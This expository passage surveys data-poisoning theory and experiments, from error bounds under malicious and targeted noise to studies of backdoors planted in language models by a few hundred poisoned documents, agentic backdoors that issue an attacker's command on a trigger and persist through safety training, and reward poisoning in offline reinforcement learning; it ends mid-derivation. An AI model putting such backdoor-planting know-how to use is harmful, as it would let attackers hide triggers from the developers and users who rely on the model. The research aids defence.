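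A learner facing an arbitrary class doesn't know where to toss coins. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, solves this problem for every class with a finite VC dimension. Under malicious noise, the resulting error comes as close as desired to

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had proved in 1999 that no learner can achieve a lower error. They had reached this figure only with more examples than there are possible inputs. With a more realistic number of examples, they reached an error of 6/7 of $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 9.5% at $\varepsilon=10\%$.

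Blanc's learner searches for a predictor that meets one condition for every rule in the class. On the examples that the rule gets right, the predictor's expected number of mistakes must be at most half the number of examples that the rule gets wrong. The true rule gets at most $\varepsilon n$ examples wrong, so the predictor's expected number of mistakes on the clean examples is at most $\varepsilon n/2$. The learner doesn't have to identify the true rule or the clean examples, because the condition covers every rule in the class. In the malicious newsletter example, each rule gets 100 newsletters right and 100 wrong. A coin flip makes an expected 50 mistakes on the 100 that the rule gets right, which is the most the condition allows.

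John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that one predictor can meet all these conditions at once if there is a good reply to every known mixture of rules. With probability 16/19, Blanc's reply uses the majority vote of seven rules drawn from the mixture. Otherwise, it uses a single drawn rule. To find the right mixture, the algorithm starts with any rule and repeatedly adds the one whose condition the current predictor violates most, with a weight that shrinks each round. Getting within $\delta$ of the optimum takes on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds and $d/\delta^2$ examples.

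A learner can reach the lowest error only if it may use predictors outside the class. Suppose there are ten inputs, and each rule in the class labels exactly one of them +1. The true rule picks input 7, which never occurs in clean data, and a malicious attacker with $\varepsilon=10\%$ inserts it with the label −1. The learner then sees all ten inputs equally often, always labelled −1. A predictor that always answers −1 makes no mistakes on new data, but it isn't in the class. A learner that may only mix rules from the class must sometimes answer +1, and Blanc shows that an attacker who chooses the input based on the learner can force an error of 10% instead of 5.6%.

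Under nasty noise, the same learner reaches $1.5\varepsilon$. It makes at most $\varepsilon n/2$ mistakes on the examples the attacker left alone and might be wrong on all $\varepsilon n$ originals the attacker overwrote. Before Blanc's paper, the best lower limit for randomized predictors was $\varepsilon$, but the following attack shows that no learner can reach it. Of 1,000 emails, 100 are copies of message A, 100 are copies of message B and the other 800 are all different. The attacker turns 99 copies of A into copies of B with the wrong label and reverses the label on the last copy of A. Message B now appears 199 times with labels split almost evenly, so the learner can only guess, which adds 5 percentage points to its error. Message A appears once, with the wrong label, and the learner can't tell it apart from the 800 ordinary messages. Doubting every such message would increase the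 overall error, so the learner gets A wrong, which adds another 10 points.

This attack works only if the learner doesn't know that A makes up a tenth of the mail. A learner that knew this would notice that A had nearly vanished and could toss a coin for both messages, for an error of 10%. Blanc proves that a learner that knows the distribution of inputs can always get its error as close as desired to $\varepsilon$. An unlabeled sample of inputs is enough if the attacker had no access to it, so an old, unsorted mail archive could be useful to the filter's owner. But there is no known efficient way to run this learner, even given a fast method for finding the rule with the fewest training errors.

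| Attack with $\varepsilon=10\%$ | Lowest guaranteed error, deterministic predictor | Lowest guaranteed error, randomized predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, unknown input distribution | 20% | 15% |
| Nasty noise, known input distribution | 20% | 10% |
| Label noise | 20% | 10% |

No single randomized learner is best against every attack. Suppose that two thirds of the labels on some input are +1. A learner must answer +1 there at least three quarters of the time to be optimal against malicious noise, but at most two thirds of the time to be optimal against label noise. Among deterministic methods, minimizing training errors is optimal against every attack in the table. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can use Blanc's malicious-noise learner, which guarantees 15% error against label noise instead of 20%.

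Randomness also helps only when some inputs recur often, as the newsletter does. If no input makes up much of the data, the learner can toss the coin once for each possible input and keep the results. The predictor is then deterministic and has almost the same error. Blanc therefore regards the old limit of $2\varepsilon$ as unsatisfactory in practice. That seems right, because an owner who found that one message made up a fifth of all mail and had contradictory labels could read the message.

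### Is choosing the examples a real advantage?

A nasty attacker is at least as strong as a malicious one with the same $\varepsilon$. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is not much stronger when the learner must run in a reasonable time and work for every distribution of inputs. The paper gives a way to convert any efficient learner with error $e$ under malicious noise into an efficient learner with an error of about $e(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon$ under nasty noise. At $\varepsilon=10\%$, this turns 11.1% into 20% and 5.6% into 15%. These match the figures in the table, so no general conversion can do better.

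If an efficient learner has to work only for one known distribution, the rate of malicious noise it can tolerate can be arbitrarily many times higher than the rate of nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues show this by assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography relies on them. For any factor $r$, they construct a class that an efficient learner can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate $\varepsilon$, although no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate $\varepsilon/r$.

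The classes in this proof are artificial, and the gap shrinks to a factor of two for a large family of ordinary methods. These methods ignore contradictions, so adding the same input twice with opposite labels doesn't change their output. Against such a method, a malicious attacker can imitate a nasty one by using two examples for each replacement. One repeats the original example with the opposite label, which cancels it, and the other is the replacement itself. An efficient method of this kind that withstands malicious noise at rate $\varepsilon$ can therefore be adapted to withstand nasty noise at any rate below $\varepsilon/2$.

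Owners often train several models and keep the one that does best on held-out data. The usual argument for this check fails against a nasty attacker, who sees all the data before changing any of it, because the models and the held-out examples are then not independent of each other. Blanc and colleagues prove in the same paper that a more careful procedure can still raise the chance of getting a good model.

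### An attacker who knows the test input

In all these models, one poisoned dataset has to do its damage across all future inputs. A loan applicant who tampers with a bank's records needs only one wrong decision. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, gave a general model of such an attacker, who sees the clean training set $D$ and the test input $x$ before changing the data. The learner $A$ doesn't know which input the attacker has in mind. Its error is the probability that some permitted change makes it answer wrongly:

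$$\Pr_{D,(x,y)}\big[\text{there is a } D'\in B(D)\text{ with } A(D')(x)\ne y\big].$$

This attacker is much stronger because it can use the whole budget again for every input. Suppose that 50 different messages each make up 0.5% of the mail and that the labels of other messages give no information about theirs. A training set of 1,000 emails contains about five copies of each, and a budget of 1% lets the attacker change ten emails. An attacker who wants to raise the overall error can relabel all copies of about two messages, which affects 1% of future mail. An attacker who knows which message is coming can use all ten changes on that one. All 50 messages, a quarter of the mail, are therefore exposed. A learner that follows the labels is wrong on nearly all of them, and one that ignores the labels and guesses is wrong on half.

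*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a general limit. A class with VC dimension $d$ can label some set of $d$ inputs in every possible way, so the label of one may reveal nothing about the others. If all but one of these inputs have probability $\varepsilon/2$, the attacker can usually relabel every copy of whichever one the learner is tested on. Every learner then has an error of at least $\varepsilon d/32$ or 1%, whichever is smaller.

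They also give a learner whose error is at most $42\varepsilon d$ when some rule in the class is perfect. The learner, a more finely tuned version of Levine and Feizi's partition method, splits the data into about $7\varepsilon n$ parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. By changing $\varepsilon n$ examples, the attacker can affect at most a sixth of the models, allowing for rounding. Each part has about $1/(7\varepsilon)$ examples, so a model trained on a clean part has an expected error of at most $7\varepsilon d$. The chance that a sixth or more of these models are wrong on a given input is therefore at most six times that, or $42\varepsilon d$. Otherwise, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong even after the attack, so the majority is right.

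The error is thus of order $\varepsilon d$, while an attacker who doesn't know the test input can force an error of only a small multiple of $\varepsilon$, whatever the VC dimension. The constant in the upper bound, 42, is more than 1,300 times the constant in the lower bound, 1/32. With $d=10$ and a budget of 0.01%, the learner guarantees an error of at most 4.2%, but at a budget of 1% the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Gao and colleagues had already found that learning remains possible if the attacker's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, and that it can fail if the share stays fixed.

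### When no rule is perfect

Often no rule in the class fits perfectly, because the same input sometimes has one label and sometimes the other. Hanneke and colleagues reduce this case to a game with a biased coin. The learner sees $n$ tosses and must predict the next one. The attacker already knows the next toss and may change some of the earlier ones.

In this game, an attacker can push any deterministic learner's error close to 100%, although someone who ignored the data and guessed would be wrong only half the time. A learner whose answer depends sensibly on the tosses predicts tails for a coin that always lands tails and heads for one that always lands heads. At some bias in between, it predicts heads exactly half the time, and the attacker picks a coin with that bias. An inequality that Michel Talagrand proved in 1995 then shows that $b$ well-chosen changes to the $n$ tosses produce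 the attacker's desired prediction with probability at least $1-2e^{-b^2/n}$. For 10,000 tosses, 300 changes (3% of the data) are practically certain to work. For a million tosses, 3,000 changes (0.3%) are enough.

Deterministic learners still have some use when the best rule is rarely wrong. Hanneke and colleagues describe one whose error is at most a constant times the best rule's error, plus a term of order $\varepsilon d$. They also prove that this constant can't be less than 2.

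Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, show that the learner can limit the damage by randomizing. In the coin game, it can draw about $1/\varepsilon$ of the tosses at random and predict their majority result. If the attacker can change 1% of the tosses, the learner draws 100, of which about one has been changed. The majority's lead is typically around ten, so one toss seldom decides the outcome. The learner's error exceeds that of the best fixed prediction by an amount of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

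For a general class, the learner picks each rule $h$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-tL(h)}$, where $L(h)$ is the share of training examples that $h$ gets wrong. The same technique is used in differential privacy, which hides whether any one person's record is in a dataset. Changing a share $\varepsilon$ of the data changes each $L(h)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, and so changes each rule's probability by a factor of at most $e^{2t\varepsilon}$. A small $t$ makes the learner hard to influence but more likely to pick bad rules. For a class of $m$ rules, the best balance is $t=\sqrt{(\log m)/\varepsilon}$, at which the adversary's influence and the bad picks each add error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon\log m}$. For infinite classes, Chornomaz and colleagues first use a small random part of the data to select a finite set of representative rules. The excess error is then of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon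 d}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

No learner can do much better. To be accurate without an attack, a learner must switch from predicting tails to predicting heads as the coin's bias rises from $\tfrac12-\sqrt\varepsilon$ to $\tfrac12+\sqrt\varepsilon$. Its chance of predicting heads therefore rises substantially over a range of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so it must rise by about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ within some step of size $\varepsilon$ in that range. The attacker picks a coin with that bias and makes it look slightly more or less biased, as needed. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that for every learner there is even a single distribution on which the excess error keeps returning to order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, however large the sample becomes.

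The learner doesn't have to keep its random choices secret. It can draw a number $r$ between 0 and 1 and predict heads if the probability it computes from the data is at least $r$. An attacker who knows $r$ still succeeds only if $r$ falls in the narrow interval over which the poison can shift that probability. The attacker can't choose a coin that sits exactly at the point where the prediction switches, as it could against a deterministic learner, because the coin's bias is fixed before the learner draws $r$.

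### How far this applies to ordinary data

The lower limits come from data designed to be as difficult as possible, and real data may be much easier. The quantity $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ is the amount of poison relative to the clean data, so an attacker who adds 30% to the clean set can force an error of 30% on some distribution. For the same amount of poison on the digits 1 and 7, Steinhardt and colleagues' upper bound on the error was only 7%, partly because the classes were well separated and the learner knew their true centres.

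Ordinary learners can also have much higher error than the formulas give. On the film reviews, adding 3% poison raised the error by 11 percentage points, while the formula for malicious noise gives an error of 3%. The formula applies to the best possible learner, when its class contains a perfect rule and it has far more examples than the VC dimension. A linear classifier over the words in those reviews has a VC dimension of almost 90,000, and it makes mistakes even without poison.

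The limits for targeted attacks assume that an input's label can be learned only from copies of that input. In ordinary data, similar inputs usually have the same label, so a learner can use them to resist an attack on one of them. The VC dimension doesn't account for this similarity. For neural networks it generally grows with the number of weights, so $\varepsilon d$ exceeds 1 even at tiny budgets and the upper bounds provide no guarantee. The bounds therefore don't rule out targeted attacks with tiny budgets, like the one by Carlini and colleagues, but they also don't explain why such attacks succeed or predict which inputs are at risk.

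Gao and colleagues looked for such differences on real data, using nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. The more accurate methods, including convolutional networks, tended to be easier to fool on a chosen input, possibly because models that fit their training data closely also fit the few examples an attacker has changed. Penalising large values did not help.

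## Language models: a share of the data or a fixed number of documents

The worst-case error limits all depend on $\varepsilon$, the attacker's share of the data. If this share also determined whether an attack on a language model works, larger models would be harder to poison. Builders collect more text for each larger model, while an attacker who posts poisoned pages on the web posts no more than before, so the attacker's share shrinks. Alternatively, an attack may need a fixed number of poisoned documents, $\lvert P\rvert\ge k$, whatever the size of the clean data.

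In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The builder then fine-tunes the model on much smaller sets of chosen examples, which teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data stated the attacker's budget as a share of that data. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used 0.1% in 2024. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poison, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

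### The same 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs that much. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every setting three times. The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

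The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, published curves that differ somewhat between model sizes at 250 documents, where the smallest model learned the behaviour latest and least strongly. At 500 documents the curves nearly coincide.

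In these runs, larger models also had larger training sets. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the poison. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual data, and the gibberish appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. They also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The planted behaviour in this test was a switch from English to German, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more examples when many of them fell in the same training step, so the number of steps containing poison may also matter.

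Fine-tuning gave similar results over a wider range. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the switch to German in more than 80% of tests from between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. For a backdoor that made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, Souly and colleagues fitted the success rate with

$$\text{success}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}},$$

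where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples. To hold success constant, $0.86^k\log n$ must stay the same, so $k$ grows only as $\log\log n$. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds between three and four to the number needed. Other formulas might fit the same results, so this one says little about much larger datasets.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues cut the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's training steps to a sixteenth, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of training. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or a way around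 a model's safety training, and that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models.

### A more harmful behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested an attack that could do real damage, in which an agent operating a computer issues the attacker's command when a trigger is present. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. With one try per test request, the attack succeeded on 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% of requests, from the smallest model to the largest. With 32 tries per request, it succeeded at least once on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%. These are averages over three training runs, and the smallest model's 32-try rate ranged from 0.5% to 30.6%.

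All three models had the same amount of clean data and the same amount of poison, roughly half a million documents. These results therefore show an effect of model size, but not whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison for the largest model, using a different and less effective trigger. The success rate in 32 tries fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). Each figure comes from one training run, so the slight rise at the lowest poison rate is probably chance.

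A few additional runs varied the dataset size, giving the three models 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. None of the models learned the behaviour from 250 poisoned documents. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the three rates should be similar, and if only their share of the data mattered, the rates should fall steadily as the dataset grows. The results fit neither pattern, but they don't settle the question because there was only one run at each size and results varied so much between runs.

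These documents were shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only an eighth as much text. Length doesn't fully explain the failure, because 2,500 of them contained more text than the earlier study's 250 and still had almost no effect. Hu and colleagues measured success after fine-tuning, while Souly and colleagues measured it right after pretraining. An attack probably needs more documents if the behaviour is harder to learn or must survive later training.

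Whether an attack needs a share of the data or a fixed number of documents matters a great deal to an outsider. If 0.13% of attempted web comments reach a training set, as Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker needs about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents and almost 400 million to place half a million. Anthropic argues that attackers are limited less by the number of documents than by access to a page that builders collect, since someone who controls one such page can make it longer. But the 2025 experiments didn't test whether one very long document can replace 250 separate ones.

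### Why smooth problems give a quadratic law

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage to a model's general quality instead of a planted behaviour. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with different poison rates, where $\varepsilon$ is the poison's share of all training tokens, and compared each with a clean model of the same design. Their measure is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

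$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}}-1\ \approx\ C\varepsilon^{a}.$$

Here perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. The power law fitted well, but the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length.

A fractional exponent is surprising because a smooth training problem should give $a=2$. Training on the mixture minimises

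$$L_\varepsilon(\theta)=(1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\varepsilon L_{\text{poison}}(\theta).$$

Let $\theta_0$ be the minimum of the clean loss, $H$ the curvature of the clean loss there, and $g$ the gradient of the poison's loss at the same point. The slope of the mixed loss must be zero at its own minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$ this means

$$H(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0)+\varepsilon g\approx 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g.$$

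The parameters move in proportion to the poison rate. But the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises it only through its curvature:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_\varepsilon)-L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_0)\approx\tfrac12(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0)^{\top}H(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0)=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g.$$

When the rise is small, $\Delta$ is nearly equal to it, so halving the share of poison should cut the damage to a quarter.

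The sensor readings follow this law exactly. Five added readings of 1.0, or 4.8% of the enlarged set, raised the sum of squared distances on the clean readings from 1.000 to 1.057. Ten would make up 9.1% and raise the sum to 1.207. Going from five to ten multiplies the share by 1.91 and the damage (the increase over 1.000) by 3.64, which is $1.91^2$.

### What heavy tails change

The argument fails if rare, extreme values carry much of the information. Suppose the sensor has no upper limit and genuine readings are heavy-tailed, with the chance that a reading exceeds $u$ falling only as $u^{-q}$, where $q>1$. A single poisoned reading could then move the mean by any amount, so the owner replaces every reading above some level $\tau$ with $\tau$.

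This cut also removes part of the genuine signal, which shifts the mean by an amount proportional to $\tau^{-(q-1)}$. The remaining poison can shift it by about $\varepsilon\tau$. A higher $\tau$ preserves more of the signal but gives the attacker more influence. The best compromise makes the two errors about equal, at $\tau\propto\varepsilon^{-1/q}$, where each is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1-1/q}$. The loss grows with the square of the error in the mean, so

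$$\Delta\propto\varepsilon^{2-2/q}.$$

For $q=3$ the exponent is 4/3, so cutting the share of poison by a factor of 10 reduces the damage by a factor of about 22, compared with 100 under the quadratic law. As the tail gets thinner, $q$ rises and the exponent approaches 2.

This calculation assumes plenty of clean data for every parameter. Halder and colleagues also solve a model in which each parameter depends on only a few examples. Most parameters then never meet a poisoned example, but one that does has too little clean data to outweigh it and is wrong by about $\tau$. The expected loss from poison is proportional to $\varepsilon\tau^2$, and the loss from cutting genuine values to $\tau^{-q}$. The best compromise gives

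$$\Delta\propto\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)},$$

or an exponent of 0.6 for $q=3$, at which a tenth of the poison still does a quarter of the damage. Simulations of both cases matched the predicted exponents.

Nobody cuts off extreme values this way when training a language model. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping after a limited time has a similar effect, because the model learns slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat and never finishes learning in the flattest ones. They found many such directions in a model with 168 million parameters, but present the connection as a hypothesis. Fractional exponents may also have a simpler source. If training stops before the clean loss reaches its minimum, that loss still has a slope, which adds a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. Over a limited range, a sum of $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$ terms can look like a single power of $\varepsilon$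 with an exponent between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues don't think this explains the results for the larger models, but on its own, a fitted exponent in that range is weak evidence for heavy tails.

### Do the findings conflict?

In the spam filter, both the share and the number of poisoned emails can matter. With a thousand emails in the training set, a spammer needed 11 new messages to turn the word "meeting" into evidence of spam. With a hundred times as many emails in the same proportions, the spammer would need 1,031, because the clean emails would contain more evidence about "meeting" to outweigh.

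Now suppose the spammer uses an invented word that no legitimate email contains. Filters often add one to every word count to avoid dividing by zero. Five spam messages containing the word then make it look about six times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, whether the collection has a thousand emails or a hundred thousand, because none of the extra legitimate mail contains the word.

A backdoor's trigger, like the invented word, is absent from the clean data, so changing the model's response to it hardly changes the clean loss. Nearly all the curvature in that direction therefore comes from the poison. In the derivation above, this makes $H$ along that direction proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ cancels out of the shift $\varepsilon H^{-1}g$. The limit on the attack is how far training moves the model before it stops. Each poisoned example moves the response to the trigger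 a little, and clean examples barely move it back. That would explain why the number of poisoned examples matters, and why smaller training steps raise the number needed.

General quality is more like "meeting", since every clean document is evidence about how ordinary text continues. The results of Souly and colleagues and of Halder and colleagues are therefore compatible. The two groups used similar poison, including gibberish after a trigger, but Souly and colleagues measured the response to the trigger, while Halder and colleagues measured the prediction of clean text. If 1% poison raises perplexity on clean text by 10%, a share of 0.00016% would raise it by only about 0.05%, even with the low exponent of 0.6. This is consistent with the normal behaviour Souly and colleagues saw without the trigger.

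This explanation works best for rare triggers and simple responses. To change how a model answers a common question, an attacker has to outweigh the pages that answer it correctly. The poisoned share of pages on that subject may then matter more than the number of poisoned pages or their share of the whole dataset.

### Further tests in 2026

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found evidence for a fixed number in *SilentCall*, where they varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the test is narrower than the fine-tuning experiments of 2025. The share still affected how easily backdoors could be discovered, because when poisoned examples outnumbered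 clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also activated without the trigger.

Larger models are not always easier to attack. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that an attack meant to cause misclassification worked almost every time on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters but at most 15% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. Another attack, meant to change the sentiment of a model's answers, worked at 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion. The steady rise in vulnerability with size that Hu and colleagues found may therefore hold only for their models and the behaviour they planted.

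*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can make poison more effective, a result that fits least well with either way of stating the budget. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. Training on these examples alone had no effect. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't. Longer training on the poison alone didn't produce this result. In a set of 30,000 examples, the attack's success rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and fell to zero when all the examples were poisoned.

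In the poisoned examples, the name and the training task always occur together, so the learner can attribute the behaviour to the task and ignore the name. Clean examples of the same task rule that out. Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a regression model in which the share of the behaviour that transfers is

$$T=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. When $q=1$ and the constants have their illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone transfers 3% of the behaviour, and adding 100,000 clean examples raises this to 76%.

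With unlimited clean data of the same kind, $T$ approaches $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. It is 77% for 5,000 and 14% for 250. The formula supports a minimum number of poisoned examples, provided the learner also sees suitable clean data, but it leaves out some effects seen in the experiments. Success fell again at very low shares, once a training step contained less than one poisoned example on average, and in one of the models enough poison worked without any clean data. A defender who trains a model on a suspicious batch of data alone may not see what the batch would do in the full training set.

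The number of poisoned examples needed varies widely between behaviours and training methods:

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Clean data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, Souly and colleagues | 250 | 12 to 260 billion tokens | Succeeded at all four model sizes |
| Switch to German, Souly and colleagues | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Success above 80% |
| Hidden action by an agent, Pallakonda and colleagues | About 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 examples | Often succeeded |
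| Attacker's command, Hu and colleagues | 250 | 15 to 100 billion tokens | Failed at all three model sizes |
| Attacker's command, Hu and colleagues | About 500,000 | 100 billion tokens | 13.1 to 92.7% in 32 tries |

### Survival through later training

Developers nearly always train a model further after pretraining, and this sometimes removes a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the backdoor that made the model switch to German weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. In fine-tuning, following the poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. Training directly against the behaviour took far fewer examples. One hundred German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor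 from the model with 6.9 billion parameters.

Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived later training much better. In their largest model, its success rate in 32 tries was 92.0% after training on example conversations, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on computer tasks. Right after pretraining, the rate was only 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the format agents use to give commands. A builder who tested the model at that point would have underestimated the danger. Ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the backdoor either, since the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

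The presence or absence of contrary evidence may also explain much of this difference. Souly and colleagues' corrective examples trained the model directly on which language to answer in, while Hu and colleagues' later training taught general skills and did not specifically correct the planted response. Earlier results from Yiming Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. They found in 2024 that a gibberish backdoor from pretraining survived later training, while backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training contains many examples of refusing such requests but none that address gibberish after an unknown phrase.

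Model size may also matter. Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor through safety training, although they had planted theirs by fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues' corrective examples worked without containing the trigger, so a builder may be able to remove a backdoor without finding the phrase that activates it, but still has to guess which behaviour the attacker planted.

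## Reinforcement learning from recorded data

In reinforcement learning, the learner uses experience of which actions were rewarded to produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Often that experience is a log that someone else recorded, and an attacker who can edit the log may be able to dictate the policy. The game between attacker and learner has the same form as in supervised learning, but the learner now estimates how the environment behaves and then plans the best course of action in it.

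### States, actions and values

Consider a machine with two states, A and B. At each step it either stays or moves to the other state. Staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0. A policy, such as "always stay", assigns an action to each state.

An action also affects later rewards, so the learner's objective is to maximize the total reward over time. Discounting keeps this total finite when the steps never end. It multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, staying forever for a reward of 1 per step is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$.

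The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{b}Q(s',b)\Big],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the average reward and $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ averages over the possible next states $s'$, weighting each by its chance $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of coming next. In either state, staying has the value $1+0.9\times10=10$ and moving has the value $0+0.9\times10=9$. The best policy takes the action with the higher value, so the machine should always stay.

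A learner that works from a log cannot try actions itself. It has only a list of transitions, each giving a state, an action, the reward and the next state. In the example, the shortest log that covers every action in each state has four transitions: (A, stay, 1, A), (A, move, 0, B), (B, stay, 1, B) and (B, move, 0, A). A simple learner estimates $P$ by counting transitions and $R$ by averaging rewards, then solves the Bellman equation with those estimates.

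### Forcing a policy by changing rewards

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, worked out how an attacker can make this learner adopt a chosen target policy $\pi^\dagger$. Their attacker has the whole log and knows the learner's method. The attacker may change the recorded rewards $r$ to any other numbers $r'$, but leaves the states and actions alone. This is the least-change form of the two-level problem:

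$$\min_{r'}\ \lVert r'-r\rVert_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi^\dagger\text{ is the only best policy for the learner's estimates from } r'.$$

The attacker chooses the norm, such as the sum of the absolute changes ($p=1$) or their Euclidean length ($p=2$).

In this form the problem may have no solution. The target action must be strictly better than the others, and however small its advantage, a slightly cheaper attack could make it smaller still. Ma and colleagues therefore require an advantage of at least some margin $m>0$ in every state:

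$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+m\qquad\text{for every other action } a.$$

This condition also removes the inner planning problem. Since the target action is the best one after any successful attack, the attacker can replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with $Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))$. The remaining conditions are linear in the rewards and action values, and the attacker's objective is convex, so a standard solver can find the globally optimal attack instead of stopping at a local optimum, as attacks on classifiers often do. Ma and colleagues treat a linear controller for a vehicle in a similar way.

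### The two-state machine under attack

Suppose the attacker wants the machine always to move, with a margin of 1. Write $V(A)$ and $V(B)$ for the values of moving from each state. The attacker has to satisfy

$$R(A,\text{move})+\gamma V(B)\ge R(A,\text{stay})+\gamma V(A)+1,$$
$$R(B,\text{move})+\gamma V(A)\ge R(B,\text{stay})+\gamma V(B)+1.$$

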